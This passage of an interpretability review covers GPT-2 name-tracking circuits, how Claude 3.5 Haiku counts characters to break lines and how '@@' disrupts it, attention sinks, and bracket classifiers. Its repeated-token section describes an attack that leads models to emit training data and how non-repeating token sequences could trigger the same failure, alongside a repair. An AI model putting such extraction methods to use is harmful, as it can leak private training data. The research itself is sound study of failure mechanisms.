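Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one average circuit for all of them. Even on ordinary sentences, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear clusters according to the order of the names. Name mover 9.9 took part in both but received very different signals in each. When the subject comes first, as in "John and Mary", several heads mark "Mary" as the second item in a pair. When "Mary" comes first, the network relies on more general cues about repeated structures. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so their exact wording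 is only suggestive. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the sentence instead.

If Franco and colleagues are right, the 26-head circuit is partly an average over different ways of finding the name. Predicting the network's behavior on a new sentence would then be harder, because one would first have to know which of these ways the network will use.

### Backup heads and the completeness test

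In the original study, Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This was surprising because, if these heads copy the answer into the output, removing them should ruin the network's performance. Other heads made up for the loss, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while the other four behaved in more varied ways.

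Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. Later work suggests that dropout is at most a partial cause. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that the negative name movers reduce the score of a word when earlier layers already favor it and it has appeared before in the text. When the name movers are removed, the right answer is favored less, so the negative name movers lower its score by less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed compensation in several families of models on ordinary training text, though it was incomplete and varied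 a lot between prompts.

The most recent explanation is that there is no spare part waiting to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened an important component by degrees instead of removing it, and measured how much a later component then contributed to the answer. They describe the contribution E with a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The strength λ is 1 in the normal network, 0 when the signal that separates the two answers is gone, and −1 when that signal is fully reversed. A component with a negative γ opposes the important component during normal operation, and opposes it less as that component weakens. In GPT-2's name-tracking circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach changed linearly with λ, and γ was negative for all seven. The apparent repair would then be a weakening of opposition already present in the normal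 network.

Their more detailed tests used four larger models judging whether statements were true or false. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. The response leveled off beyond full reversal, so the line no longer fit well there. The law can therefore predict contributions between measured conditions, but not far outside them.

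Compensation also creates a problem for judging a circuit. Imagine a network with two separate circuits that do the same job, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test. Let F(C) be the circuit's average logit difference and F(M) the full network's. For any set K of heads in the circuit, remove K from both and compute

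|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This gap should be small for every choice of K. If the network has a second circuit that the researcher missed, the network will keep working when removing K disables the first circuit, but the researcher's circuit will not.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so the researchers could test only some of them. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built sets one head at a time to look for large gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal logit difference. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

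Measuring faithfulness alone did not reveal this. A simplified circuit with half the full circuit's heads, and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The simplified circuit did much worse when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

GPT-2 sometimes picks the wrong name even in sentences of the original kind. These inputs are in-distribution for the circuit, so a good account of the mechanism should cover them. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They ran GPT-2 on 100,000 such sentences, comparing only the scores of the two names, and found 884 errors. They then measured how often several circuits made the same choice as GPT-2, separately for its correct choices and its errors.

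Under average-value ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds of circuit found by automated methods matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the network's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the network's errors. Since there were only two names to choose from, it gave the right answer in nearly 85% of the cases where GPT-2 was wrong. The best result, 41.7%, came from a circuit with 6,498 connections, many times more than the other automated circuits had.

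Averages easily hide this kind of failure. GPT-2 makes so few errors on this task that a program that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. The usual faithfulness score has the same weakness because it compares average logit differences. On this score, Zhang and colleagues gave the original circuit 0.956 out of 1.

The way researchers find circuits may also favor the parts of the network that produce right answers. Wang and colleagues chose heads by how much they changed the average logit difference. The automated methods were designed to match the network's whole output, right or wrong, but they too averaged over sentences in which GPT-2 nearly always prefers the right name. A head that pushes towards the wrong name in a few sentences, and does little in the rest, will hardly affect either average, so it is likely to be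 left out of the circuit. Average-value ablation then removes whatever was unusual about its output in those few sentences. This leaves the computation that the sentences have in common, which on this task nearly always leads to the right name.

Narrow margins, which any small disturbance could reverse, do not fully explain why the original circuit fails to reproduce most of GPT-2's errors. Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct choices that GPT-2 had made by equally narrow margins, and the circuit matched 94.9% of the correct choices but only 14.8% of the errors. The rarity of errors does not fully explain the gap either. Giving errors half the total weight in one automated search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct choices dropped from 98.7% to 91.0%.

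Not every circuit shows this gap. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one circuit found by an automated method reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct choices. The gap also depends on the method of ablation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the omitted heads' outputs with values from another sentence instead of an average, the original GPT-2 circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, though its agreement on correct choices fell to 91.2%.

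### Restoring the heads behind the errors

Zhang and colleagues next searched for heads missing from the original circuit that would help it reproduce the network's errors without spoiling its correct answers. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. They then made no further changes to the enlarged circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, of which GPT-2 got 225 wrong.

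The enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of GPT-2's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct choices fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Comparable random additions reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, until it lost about as many correct choices, reproduced 20%. The chosen heads therefore contain specific information about when GPT-2 goes wrong. But the enlarged circuit matched GPT-2 on 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct choices, so overall agreement rose by only 31 sentences in 26,000 and barely reflected the improvement.

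The additions also show how some of the errors arise. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The three-step rule doesn't depend on what Courtney gave, but the network's answer evidently does. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore seems to affect the answer largely by changing how strongly the network inhibits the subject. It is unclear which property of a word like "bone" is responsible.

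They found a second influence at the position of the correct name. Five heads in the first layer change the input that the name movers receive from that position, which makes them less likely to retrieve the name. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results are more informative than a list of failures because they connect particular mistakes to particular steps in the computation, but they do not yet amount to a forecast. To learn whether the enlarged circuit will make a mistake on a given sentence, one has to run it on that sentence with all of GPT-2's MLPs active, which is not much easier than running GPT-2. The explanation would be more useful for prediction if someone could say beforehand which objects weaken the inhibition.

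There had been earlier signs that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for sentences on which the circuit's output differed most from the network's. Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggested that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active when a sentence mentions a romantic object. The ten cases are weak evidence on their own, since four of the six used the same sentence about a kiss and the remaining four of the ten were all about basketballs. But they again show the circuit's output differing from GPT-2's on harmless sentences of the original kind, and this time GPT-2 gave the right name while the circuit usually did not.

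### The trouble with "the keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a much larger effect of the object. In their tests for *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small gave the right name as the next word on 79.7% of 300 prompts. This is not comparable with the 99.3% in the earlier paper, because Wang and colleagues only checked which of the two names scored higher. Predicting a word such as "the" would not by itself have counted as a failure in their test.

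Most of the failures involved keys. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", compared with 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for keys ranged from 75% to 93%. This may be because "the keys to" is often followed by whatever the keys open, such as "the house". In that case, GPT-2 would not be confusing the two names. The three-step rule explains how GPT-2 chooses between names, but not when it will produce a name.

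Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause of the failures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses GPT-2's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to label than the original values. The feature most strongly associated with failure already had a label referring to encryption keys, and its average activity was about 56 times higher on failed prompts than on successful ones. This suggested that GPT-2 represented the keys in the prompts as cryptographic ones, and that this disrupted its handling of the names.

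Their own checks did not support the explanation. Removing the feature should have helped with the keys prompts, but the number of correct answers fell from three to two out of 45. The feature was also the strongest sign of failure in only one of the five samples. The keys problem appeared in every sample, and anyone could have found it by sorting GPT-2's wrong answers by object.

They also tried to predict which prompts GPT-2 would fail, a problem that other researchers have studied in Meta's Llama on the same task. These predictions flag likely failures while the model is running, rather than forecasting them beforehand. The single encryption feature had an AUC-ROC of 0.839. Based on their counts of successes and failures, checking whether the prompt contains "the keys" would score about 0.838, so the feature was essentially no better than that check. A classifier that used the 100 features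 most associated with failure reached 0.927, and one that used the original internal values, without the autoencoder, reached 0.929. The internal state evidently held more information about failure than the presence of "the keys" did, though some of that information may have reflected other words in the prompt.

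## Line-breaking and word repetition: new failures found by studying attention

In the GPT-2 tests, researchers started from a rule for a whole task and designed sentences that should break it. Two later studies of larger language models started from what particular attention heads attend to. In one, a team at Anthropic worked out how a model determines when to start a new line, then found a pair of characters that disrupts this process. In the other, a team based mainly at Google DeepMind explained a known failure in which a model asked to repeat a word eventually produces unrelated text. Their explanation led them to a related failure that involves no repetition.

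### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each line will end. The model can't see the margin as a person can, because it receives only tokens, with nothing to mark how many characters each one contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

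In the main example, lines are limited to 50 characters, the last line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku should predict a newline, the token that ends a line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46, and Haiku should predict the word. To get both cases right, Haiku needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

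The counting begins in the first layer. Each token's starting list of numbers already contains information about its length, and several attention heads combine this information into an estimate for the whole line. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens instead. The position of its attention therefore shows roughly how many tokens the line contains. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output corresponds to an estimate of about

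- 4s characters while it attends to the newline
- 4(s + r) characters once it no longer attends to the newline at all

where s is the number of tokens for which it stays on the newline and r is the number over which it can then spread its attention. The head adjusts the estimate upwards if the tokens it attends to are long and downwards if they are short. One head, for example, stays on the newline for about four tokens, and during that time its output favors counts of 5 to 20 characters. When it has left the newline completely, its output favors a count of about 40.

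Each head gives only a rough estimate, but the heads switch at different points in the line, so their sum is much more precise. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. The summed outputs form a curve, with each count from 1 to 150 at its own point and neighboring counts close together. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along this curve.

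Haiku stores the width of the previous line at the newline that ended it, on a similar curve. Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two. A boundary head's query carries the current count i, and its key at the newline carries the width k. Its weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that query and key match best when

k = i + ε

for some small offset ε. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when about ε characters remain. A single head of this kind would be ambiguous, since one of them gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Haiku combines several with different offsets, which together give a good estimate across the whole range that matters.

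The last step compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. Haiku represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. When the researchers set this boundary using average values and applied it to real text, it identified where newlines belonged with an AUC-ROC of 0.91. Some of the remaining error occurs because Haiku sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

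The team also tested the account by intervening on the network. When they replaced the count in the aluminum example with the average values for other counts, Haiku's prediction of a newline changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere. After finding the first boundary head, the team also correctly predicted that there were others, because they reasoned that a single head could not produce the curved output they had observed.

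Several gaps in the account make it harder to predict Haiku's behavior on unusual documents. Suppose a document's lines are 80 characters wide at first and then 60. Haiku has to estimate a single width from several earlier lines, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether it uses the longest line or an average that favors recent ones. If it uses the longest line, it would continue to use a width of 80 characters, whereas with the average it would soon adjust. They also did not study how Haiku handles words made of several tokens, or places where a short word and a long word are both likely.

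### Two characters that upset the count

The counting heads use the previous newline as the start of the line. If they attended to something else in the line in the same way, the count should come out too low, and Haiku should act as if the line had more room than it does. The mechanism implies this error but doesn't show which characters would cause it.

To find some, the researchers looked at what the same heads do on a wider range of text. In some git diffs, which record changes to computer code, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to the string `@@` instead. A diff uses `@@` to mark off a heading that gives line numbers. The code after the heading may need its own count, so it is sensible to start again at `@@`.

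The team then inserted `@@` into the aluminum example, keeping the line the same length. The heads now attended to `@@` as well as to the newline, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break, which Haiku had originally given a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The altered text was outside the distribution of prose on which they had studied the heads. Such text is probably rare in Haiku's training data too, although `@@` is common in code.

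To test whether any odd pair of characters in the middle of a sentence would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs at the same positions. Half repeated a single character, as `@@` does. Most pairs changed the probability of a newline moderately but left it as the top prediction, and repeated characters were no more disruptive than other pairs. A few pairs disrupted the prediction substantially, including `>>`, `}}`, `||` and `@@`, and most of these have some use in code or as separators. Many of the most disruptive pairs also changed where the counting heads attended. Testing many pairs is a much better control than testing a single neutral string, and it makes the effect of `@@` hard to explain as a general reaction to strange text.

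A further test supports the idea that Haiku restarts its count at `@@`. The researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting `@@` into one of them could change its answer, whichever order the options came in. But when the part after `@@` was longer than the other text, Haiku chose the other text as the shorter one. This pattern would be expected if Haiku counts from `@@`, but not if `@@` merely confuses it.

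The mechanism therefore showed which heads to examine, why misdirected attention would matter, and which direction the error would take. Researchers found the string itself by observing those heads on more data, much as the dollar signs in the CLIP study were found by looking at what activated a neuron. Only running the model showed how large the effect was.

A search that ignored Haiku's internals could also have found `@@`. The control experiment was in effect such a search, and it found `@@` and several other disruptive strings in 180 attempts. But someone would first have needed a reason to test line-breaking with stray punctuation, and the results alone would not have explained why `||` has more effect than most other pairs. Researchers can extend the list by looking for other strings that attract these heads' attention in ordinary documents, then predicting that those strings will disrupt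 line-breaking elsewhere. Measuring the heads' attention on the altered text would only flag the problem at run time.

### The same curve in other models and tasks

A mechanism found in Haiku may not exist in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports partially reproducing it in open-weight models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Accuracy depended heavily on model family. Google's Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of line breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%. Size was a poor predictor of accuracy, since the largest GPT-2 model scored 19.7% and the much smaller Pythia-410m scored 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that training data explains the differences.

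The internal evidence followed a similar pattern. A linear predictor could recover the character count from the model's internal values with an R² of 0.87 for Gemma-2-9B but only 0.36 for GPT-2. In all seven models T-Tech examined this way, the count was easiest to recover in a layer after the first two, whereas in Haiku it was already clear by then. A researcher who expected to find Haiku's mechanism in the same place in another model would often have been wrong. T-Tech did not test whether `@@` disrupts line-breaking in these models.

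Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found closer agreement in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They began with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" and identified three heads whose combined output grows as the sentence nears its end. As in Haiku, one curve represents the current position and another the target length, and the two line up when the position reaches the target.

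The same heads also work when the text doesn't state the target length. If a text contains several random strings of equal length, Llama predicts that the next one will have that length too, and it stores the length at the punctuation that closes each string. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, then replaced its internal values at the closing marks with values from texts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. Llama then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The researchers also searched a large body of text for other places where the heads' output signaled an approaching end, and found tables drawn with plain characters and tweets quoted in news articles.

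This is good evidence that the mechanism serves more than one task. Someone who knew about line-breaking in Haiku might well have guessed that similar heads would help with other length limits. However, the researchers found most of the extra tasks by searching for where the heads were active. This shows how widely the model uses the mechanism, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted those uses.

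It is also unclear how far the curve extends. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) studied line-breaking in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. It compared the model's representation of the character count with an ideal helix, a curve that turns at a steady rate while moving steadily along its axis. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for the whole range from 20 to 300.

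They then trained two modified versions of the model on text with lines of up to 150 characters. One was trained on the correct line breaks, and the other was trained only to make its internal values match the helix. The errors below are averages over line widths of up to 300 characters.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | R² of helix, counts 20–150 | R² of helix, counts 20–300 | Average error in characters |
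|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.18 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
| Trained to match the helix | 0.93 | 0.34 | 7.3 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, so the description is clearly related to how the model counts. But the version that breaks lines best fits the helix hardly better than the original does, so the fit is a poor guide to how well a model will perform. Todd and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain the helix from the original model. This made little difference at the widths where the helix fits well, and more at greater widths. Removing the three directions in which the average values for different counts vary most had a much larger effect, raising the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

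Llama may still count past 150 characters, despite the low figure for the longer range. The fitted helix completes one turn in about 155 characters, and the model's values do not make a second turn in the same three dimensions. The researchers fitted the helix to text with lines of up to 150 characters. T-Tech found nearly the same period in three models and points out that this period matches the width of the sample it used. The period may reflect the range that researchers chose to study as much as anything in the model. Either way, someone who used the helix to predict how Llama represents a count of 250 would have been wrong.

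This bears on Haiku only indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues say the boundary heads can detect the end of a line of any width, but their test texts stopped at 150 characters. Their account of the comparison may hold beyond that point even if the shape of the curve changes, since the heads only have to match each count with a slightly larger width. The Llama result is a reason to check whether the account does hold there before relying on it.

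### Why the first token attracts attention

Haiku's counting heads attend to the previous newline by default, until enough of the line has gone by. Researchers call a token that receives attention by default an attention sink. In most language models, the main sink is the first token of the text, which is often a start marker with no meaning of its own.

This happens partly because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to put them somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. It is also the only token that never receives information from any other. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this difference to the design of these models, which lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

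Models depend heavily on these sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered them while trying to save memory by discarding old tokens from long texts. The method worked until the first few tokens were discarded, when the quality of the model's predictions collapsed. Keeping four initial tokens restored it. There are still two views of what a sink does. One is that it absorbs attention a head does not need, and the other is that it stores information that the model uses later.

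### Why a repeated word can look like the first word

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that language models asked to repeat a single word often began producing unrelated text after a while. Sometimes this text came from the model's training data, which makes the failure a security problem. They discovered it entirely by observing the models' behavior. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the failure, mainly by studying Meta's LLaMA-2.

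They found that the model creates its attention sink in two stages. First, the opening attention layer marks the first token. Heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has no others available, so it must attend to itself. This gives it a distinctive output, and a single neuron just after that layer separates first tokens perfectly from later ones. Second, a few "sink neurons" in the next layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's list of numbers. Later heads then attend strongly to that token.

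The first layer cannot directly detect whether a token comes first. It only detects whether the token can attend to anything different from itself, and this test fails on a long run of identical tokens.

Let v be the information that a head takes from one position. In the first layer, every copy of the same token supplies the same v, because these models use position only when they compute the attention weights. Suppose a text opens with k other tokens and continues with n copies of "cat". If the scores that determine the weights all lie between −B and B, the other tokens together receive at most this share of the attention:

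ke²ᴮ / (ke²ᴮ + n)

As n grows, this share approaches zero, and the output approaches v for "cat". A text consisting of a single "cat" produces exactly that output, since the token can attend only to itself. The rest of the network therefore receives nearly the same input for the last "cat" in a long run as for a "cat" that begins a text. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that the whole network's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of the token alone.

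The proof describes the limit as the number of copies grows, so the researchers tested how many copies are needed in practice. In LLaMA-2, the first layer's output for several common repeated words came close to its output for the word alone well before the text reached the model's maximum length. The sink neurons then responded to the repeated words as they do to a true first token, and later layers gave those words similarly high attention. Switching off the sink neurons greatly reduced the large values for both first tokens and repeated tokens. LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral also had sink neurons, and the number of repetitions needed to trigger them ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand.

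So far this explanation is after the fact and incomplete. Repeating some words does not create a sink in LLaMA-2. These words may need more repetitions than the researchers tried, or something outside the proposed mechanism may prevent the effect. Yona and colleagues also do not know how misplaced sinks lead a model to reproduce its training data. Forecasting which words will cause trouble, and after how many repetitions, would still require testing each word on each model.

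### Sequences that fail without repetition

On this account, a sink arises whenever a first-layer head has nothing sufficiently different to attend to, so exact repetition might not be necessary, a possibility that was not apparent from the original failure. Yona and colleagues found that, for many tokens in LLaMA-2, a single head is mostly responsible for distinguishing first tokens from later ones. Different heads do this for different groups of tokens. A sequence drawn from one group should therefore cause the same confusion, even if all its tokens are different.

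They built such sequences and found that the later tokens did acquire very large internal values, of a size otherwise seen only at the start of a text. A person who had only watched models repeat words would have had little reason to try these sequences, because the groups depend on how the first layer divides its work and the tokens in a group need not look alike. This prediction relied more on the mechanism than the `@@` illusion did, because the researchers derived both the kind of input and its expected effect from what the heads compute.

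However, the published examples confirm only the first half of the predicted failure, which is that the sequences create sinks inside the model. The researchers did not measure how often the sequences succeed as an attack, because it is hard to judge whether a model's output comes from its training data. They also found that the first layer's behavior is specific to LLaMA-2, so groups identified there cannot be assumed to work in another model, even one with similar sink neurons.

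A filter that looks for repeated words would therefore miss these sequences. The researchers instead proposed repairing the mechanism. While the model reads a text, the repair records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it should be low, and holds the neuron to that value at every later position. The first token still acts as a sink, but no other token can become one. In examples with LLaMA-1, the repaired model kept repeating the word where the original had drifted into other text.

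To check whether the repair damaged the models' other abilities, Yona and colleagues ran five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after it. LLaMA-2's scores changed by less than one percentage point on every test, and four of the five rose slightly. LLaMA-1's score fell 1.8 points on one test and barely changed on the others. Mistral's scores fell by between 0.5 and 1.1 points on all five. The researchers call these changes negligible, which is fair for the LLaMA models, but Mistral's consistent declines suggest that the repair slightly harms its performance. The first layer still cannot distinguish a long repetition from a first token, and the repair stops only one consequence of that weakness.

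Later work on sinks gives some reason to expect the explanation to hold in models whose first layer differs from LLaMA-2's. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks to the averaging that every attention head performs. Averaging information from many different tokens tends to cancel some of its variation, but the first token can draw only on itself, so it keeps all of its variation. Certain neurons then amplify this difference. The researchers could create a sink anywhere in a text by limiting which positions a token could draw on or by increasing the variation at a chosen token. If they are right, a long run of one word should resemble a first token in many models, because averaging identical values cancels nothing.

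Some newer designs may avoid the problem. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes models with a gate on each head's output, which lets a head contribute nothing when no token is relevant, so it no longer needs a sink. If misplaced sinks cause a model to drift, a gated model that forms no sinks should be able to repeat a word for much longer. Anyone with access to such a model could test this.

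## Bracket classifiers that agree in training and differ afterwards

Researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA-2 started with one network and then looked for inputs that would disrupt it. In their study of bracket classifiers, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues chose the unfamiliar inputs first, then trained 270 small transformers that might respond to them in different ways. They tested whether a network's attention on familiar strings showed how it would treat the new ones.

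### One training set, several rules

Each network had to accept or reject strings of brackets. The depth d(j) is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first j symbols. The counting rule only requires the depth to end at zero, while the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below zero. In `())(()`, for example, the depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, so the counting rule accepts the string and the nesting rule rejects it.

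Li and colleagues trained the networks on 200,000 strings of up to 40 symbols. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but nested them incorrectly, a combination absent from the training data. A network that counts brackets should accept all of these strings, and one that checks nesting should reject them all.

The networks had one, two or three layers and also differed in their number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data, and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything and 28 rejected at least 90%, including three that rejected everything. Many of the others fell in between. The number of layers mattered a great deal, since 61 of the 66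 networks that accepted everything had one layer, and all 28 that rejected at least 90% had two or three. But changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could also change the share of new strings a network rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would be right on only about three-quarters of the familiar strings, so the networks must have used some other computation there. Someone who had considered only counting and nesting, because both fit the training data perfectly, would have missed this behavior.

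### Attention to nesting violations

A position violates the nesting rule if its depth is below zero. Li and colleagues examined where each head attended from a marker at the end of the string and found two kinds that tracked violations. Violation-detecting heads attend more to violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string's final depth is below zero, and otherwise attend more to positions without violations.

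| String | Depth at each position | Violation-detecting head favors | Sign-matching head favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` (familiar kind) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 |
| `)(((` (familiar kind) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | position 1 | positions 2, 3 and 4 |
| `())(()` (new kind) | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | position 3 | all positions except 3 |

A head counted as one of these types if it showed the pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. No network had such a head in its first layer, so one-layer networks had none.

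A counting network does not need such heads, so the researchers expected them to be a sign of nesting. But they had not traced how a head's output affected the network's answer, so they did not derive this prediction from a mechanism.

A network can also follow the nesting rule without any such head. Suppose a first-layer head attends equally to the first j symbols and counts each opening bracket as 1 and each closing bracket as −1. Its output at position j is then d(j)/j, which is negative exactly where there is a violation. An MLP can mark those positions, and a second-layer head that attends equally to the whole string can detect any marks. Neither attention pattern would look like nesting. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes trained transformers that predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on familiar strings, while their attention patterns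 varied widely with the random starting weights and the training settings. Most of the patterns did not resemble the obvious method, which is to keep track of which brackets are still open.

### How well attention predicted the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a violation-tracking head rejected more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one misses some nesting networks. Li and colleagues point out that the other 32% may be using nearly even attention.

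They then tested forecasts on networks left out of the fitting. One forecast used only whether the network had a violation-tracking head. Another used a statistical model given 15 numbers that summarize attention on familiar strings, such as how much of it goes to the last tenth of the string. For comparison, a third used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The table gives each forecast's AUC-ROC for telling nesting networks from the rest.

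| Information used | Random selection of networks | Networks from an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the new networks came from the same mix of training settings as the old ones, the settings alone gave the best forecast. In the right-hand column, where this result seems to reverse, the settings-based forecast was at a disadvantage because all 30 networks in each held-out group had the same depth and weight decay. It could distinguish them only by their number of heads, which made no significant difference to the rule they learned, so it was bound to do little better than guessing.

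The column shows that attention contains information that the training settings lack. Attention could partly separate networks that had the same depth and weight decay but behaved differently by chance. Accuracy on familiar strings could hardly separate them, since every network scored nearly perfectly. Still, 0.73 is well short of certainty, and running each network on a few dozen badly nested strings would have been a far more reliable test. Attention would be more useful where nobody knows which inputs to try, but here the researchers already knew both rules and the strings that separate them. Li and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept and warn that such patterns may be harder to find in larger models.

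### Changing the rule through the training strings

The choice of training strings also affects which rule a network learns, even when the possible rules give all of those strings the same labels. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this to make predictions about networks they had not yet trained. They started from a theory that when several solutions fit the training data equally well, training tends to favor the one that keeps its performance under more kinds of small change to the weights.

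Researchers used 30 bracket classifiers to estimate how each training string affected the slack of counting and nesting solutions. Both rules reject the following two kinds of string. The first kind is well nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Adding more of these should reduce the slack of nesting solutions and make them less likely. The second kind has nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and its running count of opening minus closing brackets spends more steps below zero than above it, such as `))((((`. Adding more of these was supposed to reduce the slack of counting solutions.

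Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. With the original strings, the networks rejected 31% of badly nested strings on average. With more strings like `(())))`, the average fell to 0.4%, and every network learned to count. With more strings like `))((((`, it rose to 49.7%.

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and the first was very large. However, Wang and Murfet had intended the second kind of string to reduce slack, and when they measured slack in 15 of Li and colleagues' networks, these strings had increased it, mostly for nesting solutions. Because part of the reasoning behind the prediction was wrong, its success is only limited support for the theory.

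### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

If violation-detecting heads help a network follow the nesting rule, disabling them should make it accept more badly nested strings. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head in a network to attend equally to all earlier symbols. For this analysis, they classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads did accept more of the strings, but networks with sign-matching heads accepted fewer, so they followed the nesting rule better without their usual attention. Yet before the ablation, both kinds of head were more common in networks that followed the rule.

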